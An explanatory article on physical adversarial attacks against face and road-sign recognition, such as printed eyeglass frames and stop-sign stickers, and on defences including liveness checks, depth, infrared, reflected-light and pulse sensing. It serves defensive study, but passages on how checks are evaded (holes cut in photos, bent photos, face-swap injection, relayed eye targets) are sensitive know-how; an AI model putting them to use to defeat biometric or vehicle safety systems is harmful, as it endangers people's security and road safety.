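# Input-side detection and liveness checks as defences against physical adversarial attacks on recognition systems

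## What are physical adversarial inputs, and where does an input-side check sit?

A recognition system takes an image from a camera and identifies the person, road sign or other object in it. It does this with a recognition model, a neural network trained on labelled pictures. Phones, banks and door locks use such systems to identify people, and cars use them to read speed limits and stop signs. Since 2016 researchers have shown that a printed pattern on a pair of glasses, or a few stickers on a sign, can make the model give a wrong answer, sometimes one the attacker chose in advance. These are examples of physical adversarial inputs, which are real objects, patterns or lights in a scene that are designed to make the recognition model err when a camera captures them.

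Engineers can respond by retraining or redesigning the model. They can also leave the model unchanged and add an input-side check, which tests what the camera captured before the system accepts the model's answer. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) divides the defences of face systems into these two groups. The best-known input-side check is the liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera when the image is captured. Other checks look for a suspicious patch or marking in the image, or compare the camera's view with data from another sensor.

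### The path of one image

Consider an employee who walks up to a locked office door with a camera beside it. Her image passes through five stages:

1. The scene: her face, whatever she is wearing on it, and the light in the corridor.
2. The camera, which turns the light into a grid of pixel values.
3. The input-side check, which examines the captured image, or a short video, for signs of an attack.
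4. The recognition model, which reduces the face to a list of numbers and compares them with those of enrolled staff.
5. The decision to open the door or keep it shut, usually by comparing the model's score with a threshold.

The check may run before the model or alongside it, as long as the system waits for both results before unlocking the door. Many systems have no such check. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, describe the typical pipeline as a camera, a pre-processing step that aligns and cleans the face image, and the model. A car that reads road signs has a similar pipeline, but its camera takes many pictures of each sign as the car approaches.

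An attacker can interfere with this chain at several points. In the scene, she can wear something or stick something onto a sign. She can also tamper with the camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) presents a dotted sticker that misleads the model without changing the object in view. With access to the device or its connection, she can replace the captured image with a false one. If she can alter the training data, she can plant errors in the model before it processes an image of her face. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) call this poisoning in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*. A physical adversarial input is a realistic threat because it works at the scene alone, so the attacker needs no access to the system's data.

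### Changing pixels and changing objects

The idea began with digital images. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a model misreads it while a person sees nothing wrong. Guesmi and colleagues give the usual formal statement:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $\delta$ is the change to the pixels, and $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size. The attacker wants the smallest change that alters the answer. If she wants a particular wrong answer $t$, the condition becomes $f(x+\delta) = t$.

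Researchers have not agreed on why such small changes work. One explanation is that a model adds up contributions from many pixels, so tiny changes to each one, all in the harmful direction, produce a large change in the total. Guesmi and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear classifier, in which moving every input value by 0.5 raises the probability of one class from 12% to 82%.

An attacker who controls only the scene cannot set pixels one by one. She can put an object into part of the picture, and the camera does the rest. Wang and colleagues write the captured image as

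$$x^{adv} = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot p$$

where $M$ is a mask that equals one where the object sits and zero everywhere else, and $p$ is the object's pattern. The scene outside the mask stays as it was. When the object covers one confined region, such as a sticker or a printed panel, researchers call it an adversarial patch. An adversarial accessory is one that the attacker wears on the face or head.

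The object also has to keep working as conditions change. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties for an attack on a road. Distance and viewing angle vary continuously as a car approaches, the light and weather change, and the attacker cannot control the background. A printer cannot reproduce every colour. The pattern must also be strong enough for the camera's sensor to register it, which limits how subtle it can be.

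Lighting alone can determine whether a physical attack succeeds. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) reports an attack with fluorescent ink that hid a road sign from one detection model in 91.6% of frames at 200 lux, a dim setting, but in only 31.5% at 3,000 lux. When the aim was to make one classifier misread a sign, the same technique's success rate fell only from 100% to 84.1% over that range. A success rate for a physical attack therefore means little without the test conditions and the attack's aim.

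These constraints help the defender because physical adversarial inputs tend to be visible and confined to one area, whereas digital ones can spread an invisible change over the whole image.

### Printed glasses against face recognition

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed that attackers could fool face recognition with physical objects, not only by altering the pixels of an image. They distinguished dodging, in which the attacker tries to avoid being recognised as herself, from impersonation, in which she tries to be recognised as a chosen other person. Dodging should be easier, since any wrong answer will do. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) call dodging "evasion" in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Kilany and Mahfouz call it "obfuscation".

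Sharif and colleagues first tried digital changes to the whole face. These succeeded every time and altered each facial pixel by only 1.7 on average. But when the team printed such patterns and scanned them back in, the average error per pixel was 22.9, about thirteen times the size of the change itself. Because nobody could wear a pattern that fine, the team confined it to the front of a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6% of the face image. They also stopped trying to make the pattern invisible and aimed for glasses that a bystander might take for ordinary, if loud.

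Three of the four authors wore the printed frames in front of a camera. The team tested the frames on two networks it had trained, one to tell ten people apart and the other 143, with accuracies of about 97% on ordinary photographs. All three wearers dodged recognition by the larger network in every image. Against the smaller one, they succeeded in 100%, 97% and 80% of images. The wearer with the 80% rate never fooled the network with frames of the normal size, and succeeded only after the team enlarged them to 10% of the image. The authors suspect that the network had come to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person available to them who wore glasses in his training photos.

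Impersonation was less consistent, and its success depended heavily on who wore the glasses and whom they were meant to imitate. In the usually quoted results, from the ten-person network, one wearer passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.9% of images, another passed as her own co-author in 88%, and the third, again wearing the larger frames, passed as the actor Clive Owen in 16.1%. On the 143-person network, two impersonations worked every time and the third worked in 16.2% of images.

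A stricter decision threshold helped somewhat. When the team required the ten-person network to be at least 85% confident, the success rate of the Jovovich impersonation fell from 87.9% to 48.5% and that of the Clive Owen impersonation fell to zero, but the co-author impersonation still worked in 75% of images. The stricter threshold also made the network reject more genuine users, accepting 92.3% of their attempts. Both perfect impersonations on the larger network still worked at a threshold of 90%.

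The conditions favoured the attackers. They knew the networks' internals completely, the room had no exterior windows, and the wearers stood at a fixed distance with a neutral expression. This setup was reasonably close to a door inside a building, but much less like a street camera. There was also no input-side check between the camera and the network.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs because conditions on the road are much less stable. They put black and white stickers, shaped to look like street art or vandalism, on a real stop sign and tested two classifiers they had built. The first covered 17 common American signs and was 91% accurate. It classified the stickered sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every image taken from fixed positions 5 to 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. The team then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a smartphone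 on the car, and took every tenth frame. The classifier output the attackers' chosen label in 84.8% of those frames, and it classified the clean sign correctly in every frame. With the second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, the attack succeeded in 80% of images from fixed positions and 87.5% of frames from the car.

A classifier only names what is in an image, but a car must also find the sign. Eykholt and colleagues cropped their images to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer less often, in 70% and 60% of cases, though they still misread the sign in some way in 90% and 100%. Other researchers reported at the time that these stickers did not fool detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. Eykholt and colleagues responded with an improved version that fooled them.

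In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, on four commercial car models. They tested hiding attacks, which aim to stop the system from detecting a sign. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the best attacks worked every time on the functions they did defeat. One likely reason most attacks failed is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a hiding attack must succeed at every moment of the approach.

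In an appearing attack, which makes the system report a sign that is not there, the same memory helps the attacker, because a single success is enough. This probably partly explains the much higher success rate in a later study. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 97% success in making commercial cars display false speed-limit or children-crossing signs. The test covered few vehicles, with ten passes for each scenario on one sunny afternoon, so the exact figure should be treated with caution. Even so, the 6.67% does not prove that production cars are safe.

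### Photos, glasses and injected video

People who write about face security often treat three kinds of deception as one, though they call for different defences. In the oldest kind, the attacker holds up a photo of someone else, replays a video of them or wears a mask of their face. Security engineers call these presentation attacks, and they call automatic detection of them presentation attack detection (PAD). Liveness checks, the best-known part of PAD, can detect the copied face if they can tell paper, a screen or silicone from a living person.

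Adversarial glasses differ from photos and masks because the face behind them is alive and belongs to the wearer. The glasses carry a pattern built to make the recognition model err. Sharif and colleagues note that liveness detection can largely stop photos and masks, and they present their glasses as a different class of attack. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023) defines a presentation attack as the presentation of any artefact or human characteristic to a biometric sensor in order to interfere with the system's policy. That definition covers worn adversarial glasses as well as photos and masks, but whether a product that detects presentation attacks will detect the glasses has to be tested. The standard does not cover a sticker on a stop sign, because no biometric sensor is involved.

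In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a false image or video into the system behind the camera, for instance through software that poses as a camera. Checks of the physical scene cannot detect this, because the image did not come from the scene. A check may still search the image for traces of editing, but anything it infers about the person relies on material the attacker supplied. The ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the capture device, so a product can do well in a test under that standard and remain open to injection. The defence against injection is to secure the camera and its connection to the system.

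### Responses of a check, and what the attacker knows

A check that finds something suspicious can reject the input, repair it or raise an alarm. Rejection suits a locked door, where users can take off their glasses and try again. It suits a car less well, because a system that refuses to read a stop sign has missed it, which may be all the attacker wanted. To repair an image, the system removes or covers the suspicious region and passes the rest to the recognition model. Kilany and Mahfouz mention methods that clean only the images already flagged as adversarial, since cleaning genuine ones would cause more honest users to be turned away. An alarm leaves the decision to a guard, a driver or a slower process.

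How well these attacks work depends on what the attacker knows. Sharif and colleagues and Eykholt and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the recognition model, known as a white-box setting. An attacker with partial knowledge may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. Sharif and colleagues did this with Face++, a commercial face recognition service, and all the impersonations they attempted succeeded, although only with digital images. An attacker with no knowledge of the target designs the object to fool a different model and hopes it also fools the target, as in the tests on commercial cars. Guesmi and colleagues call this last approach grey-box, while many others call it black-box.

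An attacker's knowledge of the check is separate from her knowledge of the recognition model. She may have a perfect copy of the model without knowing that a check screens the model's inputs. If she does know about the check, she can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat both the check and the model. A detection rate measured against attackers who were unaware of the check is weak evidence of how well it would detect an adaptive attack.

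### Counting a check's errors

A check can err by letting an attack through or by turning away someone honest. The standard measures have unwieldy names, attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), but both are simple fractions:

$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{attacks of one type that the check accepts}}{\text{all attacks of that type}}$$

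$$\text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine presentations that the check rejects}}{\text{all genuine presentations}}$$

ID R&D, a vendor of liveness software, gives a hypothetical example with counts chosen for convenience. For simplicity, the table groups the example's attacks into a single type.

| | Presented | Accepted by the check | Rejected by the check | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 10,000 | 9,580 | 420 | BPCER = 420 / 10,000 = 4.2% |
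| Attacks | 1,000 | 4 | 996 | APCER = 4 / 1,000 = 0.4% |

In the example, the recognition model then accepts three of the four attacks that got past the check, so 0.3% of all attacks succeed. It also rejects five of the 9,580 remaining genuine users, whereas the check rejected 420. An operator can usually lower BPCER by making the check more lenient, but this raises APCER, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Road-sign recognition has no equally settled pair of measures, but the same two errors occur. There, a false rejection means that the check treats an ordinary sign as an attack.

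APCER is measured separately for each type of attack because an average can hide a weakness to one type. ISO/IEC give an example in which a tester presents ten types of attack, 100 times each, to two systems. One system stops every attack of nine types but none of the tenth, for 90% overall. The other stops 85% of each type. The first system is less secure despite its better average, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type gets in every time. The standard also warns that error rates measured on one set of attack objects may not hold for a different set. If a check has an APCER of 0.4% on printed photos, its APCER for adversarial glasses is still unknown until someone tests it with them.

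## What does a liveness check measure?

A sharp photo of an employee contains most of what a recognition model needs to identify her. A liveness check tests whether she is actually standing at the door. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) describes how these checks can measure anatomical characteristics or voluntary and involuntary reactions. Each check relies on some physical difference between a face and a copy, such as the flatness of paper or the lack of blood flow in a mask.

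*A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Pooshideh, 2022) sets out two distinctions that recur in this field. An active check requires the user to do something, such as turn her head, while a passive check does not. A hardware-based check needs a special sensor, while a software-based check works with images from an ordinary colour camera.

### Texture and image quality in a single picture

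When an attacker holds a printed photo up to a door camera, the camera takes a picture of a picture. The extra step loses detail and leaves traces. Prints are made of coloured dots and tend to look smoother than skin. If the attacker uses a screen instead, its pixel grid can interfere with the grid of the camera's sensor and produce wavy bands called moiré patterns. Glass and glossy paper also give more mirror-like reflections than skin.

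Older checks measured such traces with fixed formulas. Pooshideh found that more than 45% of the studies in this tradition used local binary patterns, which describe the texture around each pixel. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its eight neighbours, read clockwise, have values of 90, 95, 102, 110, 108, 99, 97 and 101. Each neighbour darker than the centre gets a 0 and the others get a 1, which gives the binary number 00111001, or 57. The software repeats this for every pixel and counts how often each code occurs. A classifier trained on genuine faces and copies then labels the image by which group its counts resemble. Brightening the whole image by a constant amount doesn't change the codes, but they depend on fine detail, so the method needs a sharp image.

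Newer checks leave the choice of features to a neural network. The simplest way to train one is to label each picture "genuine" or "attack". Yu, Zhao and Lei (2022), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, warn that a network trained this way can learn to recognise the bezel of a tablet or the background and neglect the face. Raha and Chae (2025), in *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image*, deliberately include some of the area around the face so that their network can detect the edge of a sheet or screen. This cue disappears if the copy fills the camera's view. Their network is small, with about 170,000 parameters, and its average error rate was 2.7% on their own dataset of 60 people. Its input is only 32 by 32 pixels, which can hardly preserve print dots or skin texture, so it probably relies on coarser cues.

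Another training method pushes the network towards the shape of the face. For each genuine picture the developers supply an estimated depth map, and for each flat copy they supply a map of zeros. The network has to reproduce these maps by minimising

$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\left(D_{ij}-D^{gt}_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the network's depth value at one point, $D^{gt}_{ij}$ is the supplied value, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map. Despite the name "depth", no sensor has measured any distance. The network infers the shape from shading and texture in a flat image, and it can be wrong.

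Results on one dataset often don't carry over to another. Yu and colleagues trained methods on one public dataset, tested them on a second, and reported the average of the two error rates. Guessing would give 50%. A check based on local binary patterns had an error of 55.9% in one direction and 57.6% in the other. CDCN, a network trained with depth maps, had errors of 15.5% and 32.6%, although it had averaged 6.9% on the hardest test within a single dataset. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to differences in lighting and camera resolution. High-quality prints and realistic masks can also defeat checks of image quality, because they leave fewer of the expected traces.

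### Movement on request

A liveness check can test for blinking, which a photo cannot do. The system records a short video, and software marks points around each eye and tracks the ratio of the eye's height to its width. A brief dip in the ratio counts as a blink. Attackers can get around this by simply cutting holes in the photo and blinking through them. They can also replay a video, which already contains small head movements as well as blinks.

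Motion can expose some copies even when the system doesn't prompt the user. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues describe checks that compare the movement of the face with that of the background. A real person's head moves independently of the wall behind it, whereas a face and background shown on a tablet move together when the attacker's hand shakes. A screen on a fixed stand doesn't shake, so some checks also treat complete stillness as suspicious.

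Random prompts are meant to stop recordings. Some systems have the user turn left, smile and cover one eye in an unpredictable order. *Seeing is Living* (2022) notes that others have the user read out digits. A recording will almost certainly show the wrong actions. An attacker using a real-time face swap can still follow the prompts, because she performs the actions herself while software puts the victim's face over hers.

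*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such prompts still help. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 sessions using one of two public face-swap tools. The swaps reached the system through a virtual camera, so these were injection attacks. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions. One part of the system verified each action, for example by calculating the angle of the head. A separate neural network, trained earlier on other forgeries, searched the frames for signs of a swap. The actions were mainly meant to make the swap software produce more errors for the network to find.

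The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine session. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 averaged over the actions. Some of this gain may come from more footage, since the comparison is between one short segment and at least five. The gains for single types of action were much smaller, and with only six people none was statistically clear. Covering part of the face made one tool harder to detect, lowering AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. That tool was running a feature that keeps hands in front of the swapped face.

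The complete system wrongly accepted two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and wrongly rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). Response time gave a further clue, as the median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds for genuine users and 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two tools, though these figures include the delay of the virtual camera.

### Gaze and pupil reflexes

Conscious reactions vary so much that a delay of half a second means little. Reflexes are more regular. Kably (2026), in *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification*, proposes displaying a target that moves and changes brightness at random while an infrared camera records the direction of gaze and the width of the pupil. The eye follows an unpredictable target after roughly 150 milliseconds, and the pupil contracts about 290 milliseconds after the light increases. The score rises when both responses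 match the target, and falls with a penalty for implausible timing:

$$\Phi = \frac{(\tau_g-150)^2}{2\sigma_g^2} + \frac{(\tau_p-290)^2}{2\sigma_p^2}$$

Here $\tau_g$ and $\tau_p$ are the measured delays of gaze and pupil in milliseconds, and $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_p$ are the normal spreads of those delays. With spreads of 20 and 30 milliseconds, a face swap that adds 25 milliseconds to both delays raises the average penalty by about 1.1, and one that adds 50 milliseconds raises it by about 4.5. In Kably's simulation, AUC was 0.717 with 25 milliseconds of added delay and about 0.95 with 50. Ten rounds with new targets raised the 25-millisecond AUC to 0.966. A swap with no added delay was undetectable with any number of rounds.

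Kably, who works for the company Konelia, tested the proposal only in simulation, without people or real attacks. The simulation drew its delays from published medical ranges and assumed spreads, so it shows only that the idea works if those assumptions hold. An attacker could also relay the target to an accomplice and send back images of the accomplice's eyes. The timing score can then be good because the eyes are real, and faster cameras would not fix this. Kably suggests checking the iris continuously to detect such an attack.

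### Light reflected from skin and eyes

Light returns from a face far faster than any muscle can move. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Face Flashing*, built a check on this fact. A phone about 20 centimetres from the user flashes random colours while its front camera films the reflection. For each colour channel, the brightness the camera records at a point is approximately

$$I = E \times R$$

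where $E$ is the light reaching that point and $R$ is the share the surface reflects. If the colour on the screen changes and the face does not, the ratio of two brightness readings at the same point reveals how the light changed. If two points receive the same light, the ratio of their readings reveals how their surfaces differ. The system uses the first ratio to check timing and the second to check the face.

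The timing check relies on the fact that screens draw images row by row and cameras capture them the same way. The phone displays a belt of one colour, a quarter of the screen high, on a background of another. Because the screen draws this belt at a known instant, its reflection should alter a predictable strip of the camera image. Four simple regression models estimate the belt's position from that strip, and the system compares the estimates with the true position over many frames. If an attacker uses a screen to imitate the reflection, that screen has to detect the new colour and wait for its own next redraw, and by then the camera has captured part of the strip. A 60 Hz screen draws the belt in 1/240 of a second, and the check tolerates a delay of about half that, or 2 milliseconds.

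For the second check, the software divides the brightness of each point by that of a reference point, shrinks the result to 20 by 20 values and passes it to a small neural network. Tang and colleagues tested this part alone on frames from genuine users and from replays on four screens. It rejected 75 of 3,000 genuine frames and accepted none of the 3,000 replayed ones. Its accuracy ranged from 99.83% in steady indoor light to 97.33% outdoors at night, and the most violent shaking reduced it to 60%. The test included no masks. Tang and colleagues concede that a silicone mask may pass, and that an attacker with extremely fast equipment could meet the timing limit. The check fails if the attacker controls the phone, because she can then learn the colours in advance.

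Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2021), in *Aurora Guard*, use the reflection to recover the shape and material of the face. They model the brightness of a point as

$$F = \rho\,(k_a + k_r\cos\theta)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light the surface reflects, $k_a$ is the strength of the room light, $k_r$ is the strength of the screen light, and $\theta$ is the angle between the screen's light and the direction the surface faces. The software subtracts one frame from another taken under a different screen light and divides by the known change in $k_r$. The room light cancels out and leaves $\rho\cos\theta$.

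Suppose the light hits the forehead straight on, where $\cos\theta$ is 1, and the side of the nose at 60 degrees, where it is 0.5. If the skin reflects equally well at both points, the value at the nose is half that at the forehead. On a flat photo the angle hardly changes, but the ink may be darker at the nose and produce the same difference. A single value is therefore not enough to tell dark material from a surface that is turned away from the light. A neural network has to use the pattern across the whole face to tell them apart.

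The system accepts the user only if more than half of the frame pairs look live and the sequence of lights it infers matches the one it sent. It works well when the surroundings are dimmer than 800 lux, which excludes most outdoor daylight. *Aurora Guard* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, compared it with a depth camera on the copies most likely to defeat texture checks and found that the two performed similarly.

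The eye can also be the reflecting surface. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) describes a check in which a screen displays shapes in random order and the camera records their reflections in the user's eye. The reflections must appear in the same order as the shapes. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics professor, presented the check as a defence against injected deepfakes, which would have to reproduce each reflection in real time.

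### Depth

A depth sensor measures the distance to many points on the face, and three types are common. A structured-light sensor projects a known pattern and calculates distance from how the face displaces it. A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to return, and light from a point 25 millimetres further away returns about 0.17 billionths of a second later. A two-camera system compares two views, between which nearby points shift more than distant ones. Yu and colleagues rate time of flight as better than structured light outdoors and at longer range, but more expensive.

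In this example, a face is about 90 centimetres from the camera, close to the longer of the two distances at which Raha and Chae filmed their volunteers. The sensor measures the depth at five points, spaced 30 millimetres apart on a horizontal line through the tip of the nose. The depths below are invented but plausible.

| Object | Depth at the five points (mm) | Nearest to farthest (mm) | Deviation from a straight line (mm) |
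|---|---|---|---|
| Living face | 945, 925, 900, 925, 945 | 45 | 16.6 |
| Flat photo, held straight | 911, 909, 910, 911, 909 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Flat photo, tilted | 891, 899, 911, 919, 930 | 39 | 0.8 |
| Photo bent around a curve | 930, 908, 900, 908, 930 | 30 | 12.4 |

A rule that requires at least 20 millimetres between the nearest and farthest points would reject the straight photo and accept the tilted one. A better rule fits a straight line through the depths, which removes the effect of tilting, and then calculates the root-mean-square deviation of the points from that line. With a threshold of 5 millimetres, the face passes and both flat photos fail.

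The bent photo also passes. Pooshideh notes that attackers bend photos, or cut a hole and put their own nose through it, to give the paper depth. The photo in the example curves from side to side but is straight from top to bottom, so a second line of measurements down the face would expose it. Practical systems use the whole depth map, often with a trained classifier to make the decision. A realistic mask passes even when depth is measured perfectly, because it is shaped like a face.

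### Near-infrared and thermal images

Near-infrared cameras record light just beyond the visible range, usually from a small lamp beside the lens. Skin reflects this light differently from paper and many mask materials. An ordinary phone screen emits almost none of it, so a face replayed on one tends to look dark or blank. Yu and colleagues rate these cameras as good against prints and replays, medium against masks, and poor at longer distances. They report that modules combining a colour and a near-infrared camera are popular for access control.

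A thermal camera needs no lamp because it records the heat that the face gives off. Paper and screens do not have the temperature pattern of a face, and a mask covers the wearer's pattern at least partly. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with latex and hard resin masks in visible, near-infrared and thermal video. Texture-based checks detected the masks best in the thermal images and worst in the near-infrared ones. The experiment covered only one set of masks and one family of algorithms, but it is a reason not to assume that every infrared camera will stop a mask. A thin mask that warms up on the wearer's face is likely to be harder to detect than a cold one. Cost is also an obstacle, since most phones and laptops have no thermal camera.

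### Pulse from changes in skin colour

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face, where it absorbs a little more light. The resulting colour change is too small to see, but an ordinary camera can record it. Researchers call the technique remote photoplethysmography. A basic version works as follows:

1. Software finds the face in each frame and follows areas of bare skin, such as the forehead and cheeks.
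2. It averages the colour over each area, which suppresses the random noise of single pixels. The green channel usually carries the strongest signal.
3. It removes slow drifts in brightness and keeps only changes at plausible heart rates, for example between 0.7 and 4 cycles per second.
4. It calculates how strong the remaining signal is at each frequency.
5. It takes the strongest frequency and multiplies it by 60. A peak at 1.2 cycles per second means 72 beats per minute.

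A liveness check depends less on the exact heart rate than on whether the signal's frequency spectrum has a clear peak. A mask blocks most of the light that would reach the skin and return, so the signal from a mask tends to be noise. Some checks also compare areas of the face, which should pulse at the same rate. The frequency method takes time, because a ten-second video can only distinguish heart rates that differ by about six beats per minute or more. Yu and colleagues describe a faster method that compares the signal's shape across parts of the face and can detect a mask within one second.

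Head movement, changing light and poor video can all hide a genuine user's pulse. A replayed video of a living person may retain a weak pulse, so it could pass the check. Pulse detection is therefore more useful against masks than against replays, and it complements a depth camera, which has the opposite strengths.

### Physical measurements and learned models

Few of these checks are entirely physical. *Face Flashing*, for example, relies on light for timing but uses a neural network to assess the shape of the face. A printed pattern cannot change the speed of light, but it might influence the pixel values that determine the network's output. The protection a separate sensor adds therefore depends partly on which steps use a learned model. The table shows the usual division between physical measurement and learned models, though individual products differ.

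| Family | Physical measurement | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour image | Brightness and colour of each pixel, sometimes converted to texture codes by a fixed formula | Classifies the image as live or copied, in some systems after estimating a depth map |
| Movement on request | Movement between frames and the time taken to respond | Locates the face, eyes and hands, and in some systems looks for signs of a face swap |
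| Gaze and pupil | Direction of gaze, pupil width and the delay of each | Can locate the eye and pupil, while Kably's score itself is a fixed formula |
| Reflected light, *Face Flashing* | Colour of the reflection and when it reaches the camera | Regression models estimate the belt's position, and a neural network judges the face |
| Reflected light, *Aurora Guard* | Change in brightness between two screen lights | Estimates depth, material and the sequence of lights, and classifies the face as live or copied |
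| Depth | Distance to each point | Often classifies the depth map, though a simple check can use a fixed threshold |
| Near-infrared and thermal | Reflected near-infrared light or emitted heat | Usually classifies the image |
| Pulse | Small colour changes in the skin over time | Locates the face, and in some systems estimates the pulse or classifies the signal |

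## Does a liveness check catch a live person wearing an adversarial accessory?

Suppose an intruder walks up to an office door in printed glasses that make the recognition model identify her as an employee. She is a living person, so the liveness check correctly accepts her, and the door can still open for her.

Sharif and colleagues expected liveness checks to stop most photos and masks, but they did not test their glasses against one. Later researchers rarely ran such a test either. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares its own physical attack with seven earlier ones, which include glasses, hats, stickers and masks. Researchers had tested only two of the eight against commercial anti-spoofing (PAD) systems, and Yang was the lead author of both.

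### Cues that survive the accessory

Glasses change few of the cues that liveness checks measure. The wearer can still turn her head on request, and her blinks stay visible unless the lenses hide them. Her pulse still shows in the bare skin of her forehead and cheeks, and a depth camera records a real chin and real cheeks. The 2016 frames covered only about 6% of the face image, so a check that assesses the whole face still has plenty of real skin to measure. A texture check might detect print dots on the frames, but only if the image is sharp and the developers trained the check to flag a small printed area.

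Depth and infrared sensors could help against flat objects. Yang and colleagues show sample images in which a flat patch on a face stands out to both sensors, and they conclude that anti-spoofing software can easily detect it, but they do not report a detection rate for flat patches. Glasses are harder to judge than a patch on a cheek because ordinary frames also stand out from the face and reflect infrared light differently from skin.

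A liveness check has to work for people who wear glasses, and accommodating them can make it less secure. In 2019, researchers at Tencent reported that Apple's Face ID examined the eye area less closely when a user wore glasses, which weakened its liveness check.

### Detectors trained on partial disguises

Presentation attack detection (PAD) covers more than liveness, and the ISO/IEC definition of a presentation attack includes adversarial glasses. A developer can therefore collect pictures of living people in disguise, label them as attacks and train a detector to find the disguise.

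The SiW-Mv2 dataset, which has 785 videos of genuine faces and 915 videos of attacks in 14 categories, can be used to test this. Besides prints, replays and full masks, the attacks include paper glasses, novelty "funny eye" glasses and three kinds of make-up: obfuscation (to hide the wearer's identity), impersonation (to imitate someone else) and cosmetic. In *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework*, Taraghi, Aghaei and Moghaddam (2026) compared their detector with SRENet, an earlier detector, on this dataset. In the table, "average error" is the mean of APCER and BPCER, and "detected at 1%" is the share of attacks a detector catches when its threshold is set to reject 1% of genuine faces.

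| Disguise | SRENet, average error | SRENet, detected at 1% | Taraghi and colleagues, average error | Taraghi and colleagues, detected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper glasses | 1.1% | 44.8% | 0% | 100% |
| "Funny eye" glasses | 1.1% | 31.2% | 0.19% | 100% |
| Obfuscation make-up | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Impersonation make-up | 3.6% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Cosmetics | 2.7% | 87.5% | 1.34% | 91.66% |

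SRENet's results for paper glasses depend heavily on the threshold. Its average error is only 1.1%, but at a threshold that may reject slightly more than 1% of genuine faces. When the limit on rejected genuine faces is exactly 1%, SRENet misses more than half of the paper glasses. The newer detector has the same weakness on other attacks. Its average error on silicone masks is 2.69%, but it detects only a quarter of them at the 1% limit.

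These results show that a detector can learn to flag a disguise on a living face, but they are weaker evidence about adversarial glasses, because the paper glasses carried no pattern designed to mislead a recognition model. Each rate is also based on few attacks, since the 915 attack videos average about 65 per category and only some of them were available for testing.

Taraghi and colleagues used the dataset's "known attack" protocol, which tests the detector on new people but familiar types of attack. The detector that scored perfectly on paper glasses had already trained on other people wearing paper glasses, so its score doesn't measure the error rate for a type of accessory missing from the training data. The paper describes unseen types as a major challenge and leaves them for future work.

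Taraghi and colleagues built the detector mainly for disguise make-up, which combines cosmetics with latex or silicone pieces and can look natural even to people. Such a disguise may alter the nose of one person and the cheeks of another, so the detector examines the face in parts:

1. A neural network looks at the whole face and produces a heatmap of the areas that most influence its decision.
2. Software cuts the face into seven regions: forehead, left eye, right eye, left cheek, nose, right cheek, and mouth with chin.
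3. A separate small network describes each region as a list of 16 numbers.
4. The software multiplies each list by a weight taken from the heatmap, so that the regions most likely to matter count for more.
5. A final network combines the seven lists and classifies the face as genuine or disguised.

On one split of the data, the whole-face network alone had an APCER of 8.52% and a BPCER of 12.32%. The seven regional networks without weights had 6.98% and 13.01%, and the complete system had 5.37% and 10.27%. Inspecting regions of the face therefore helped modestly.

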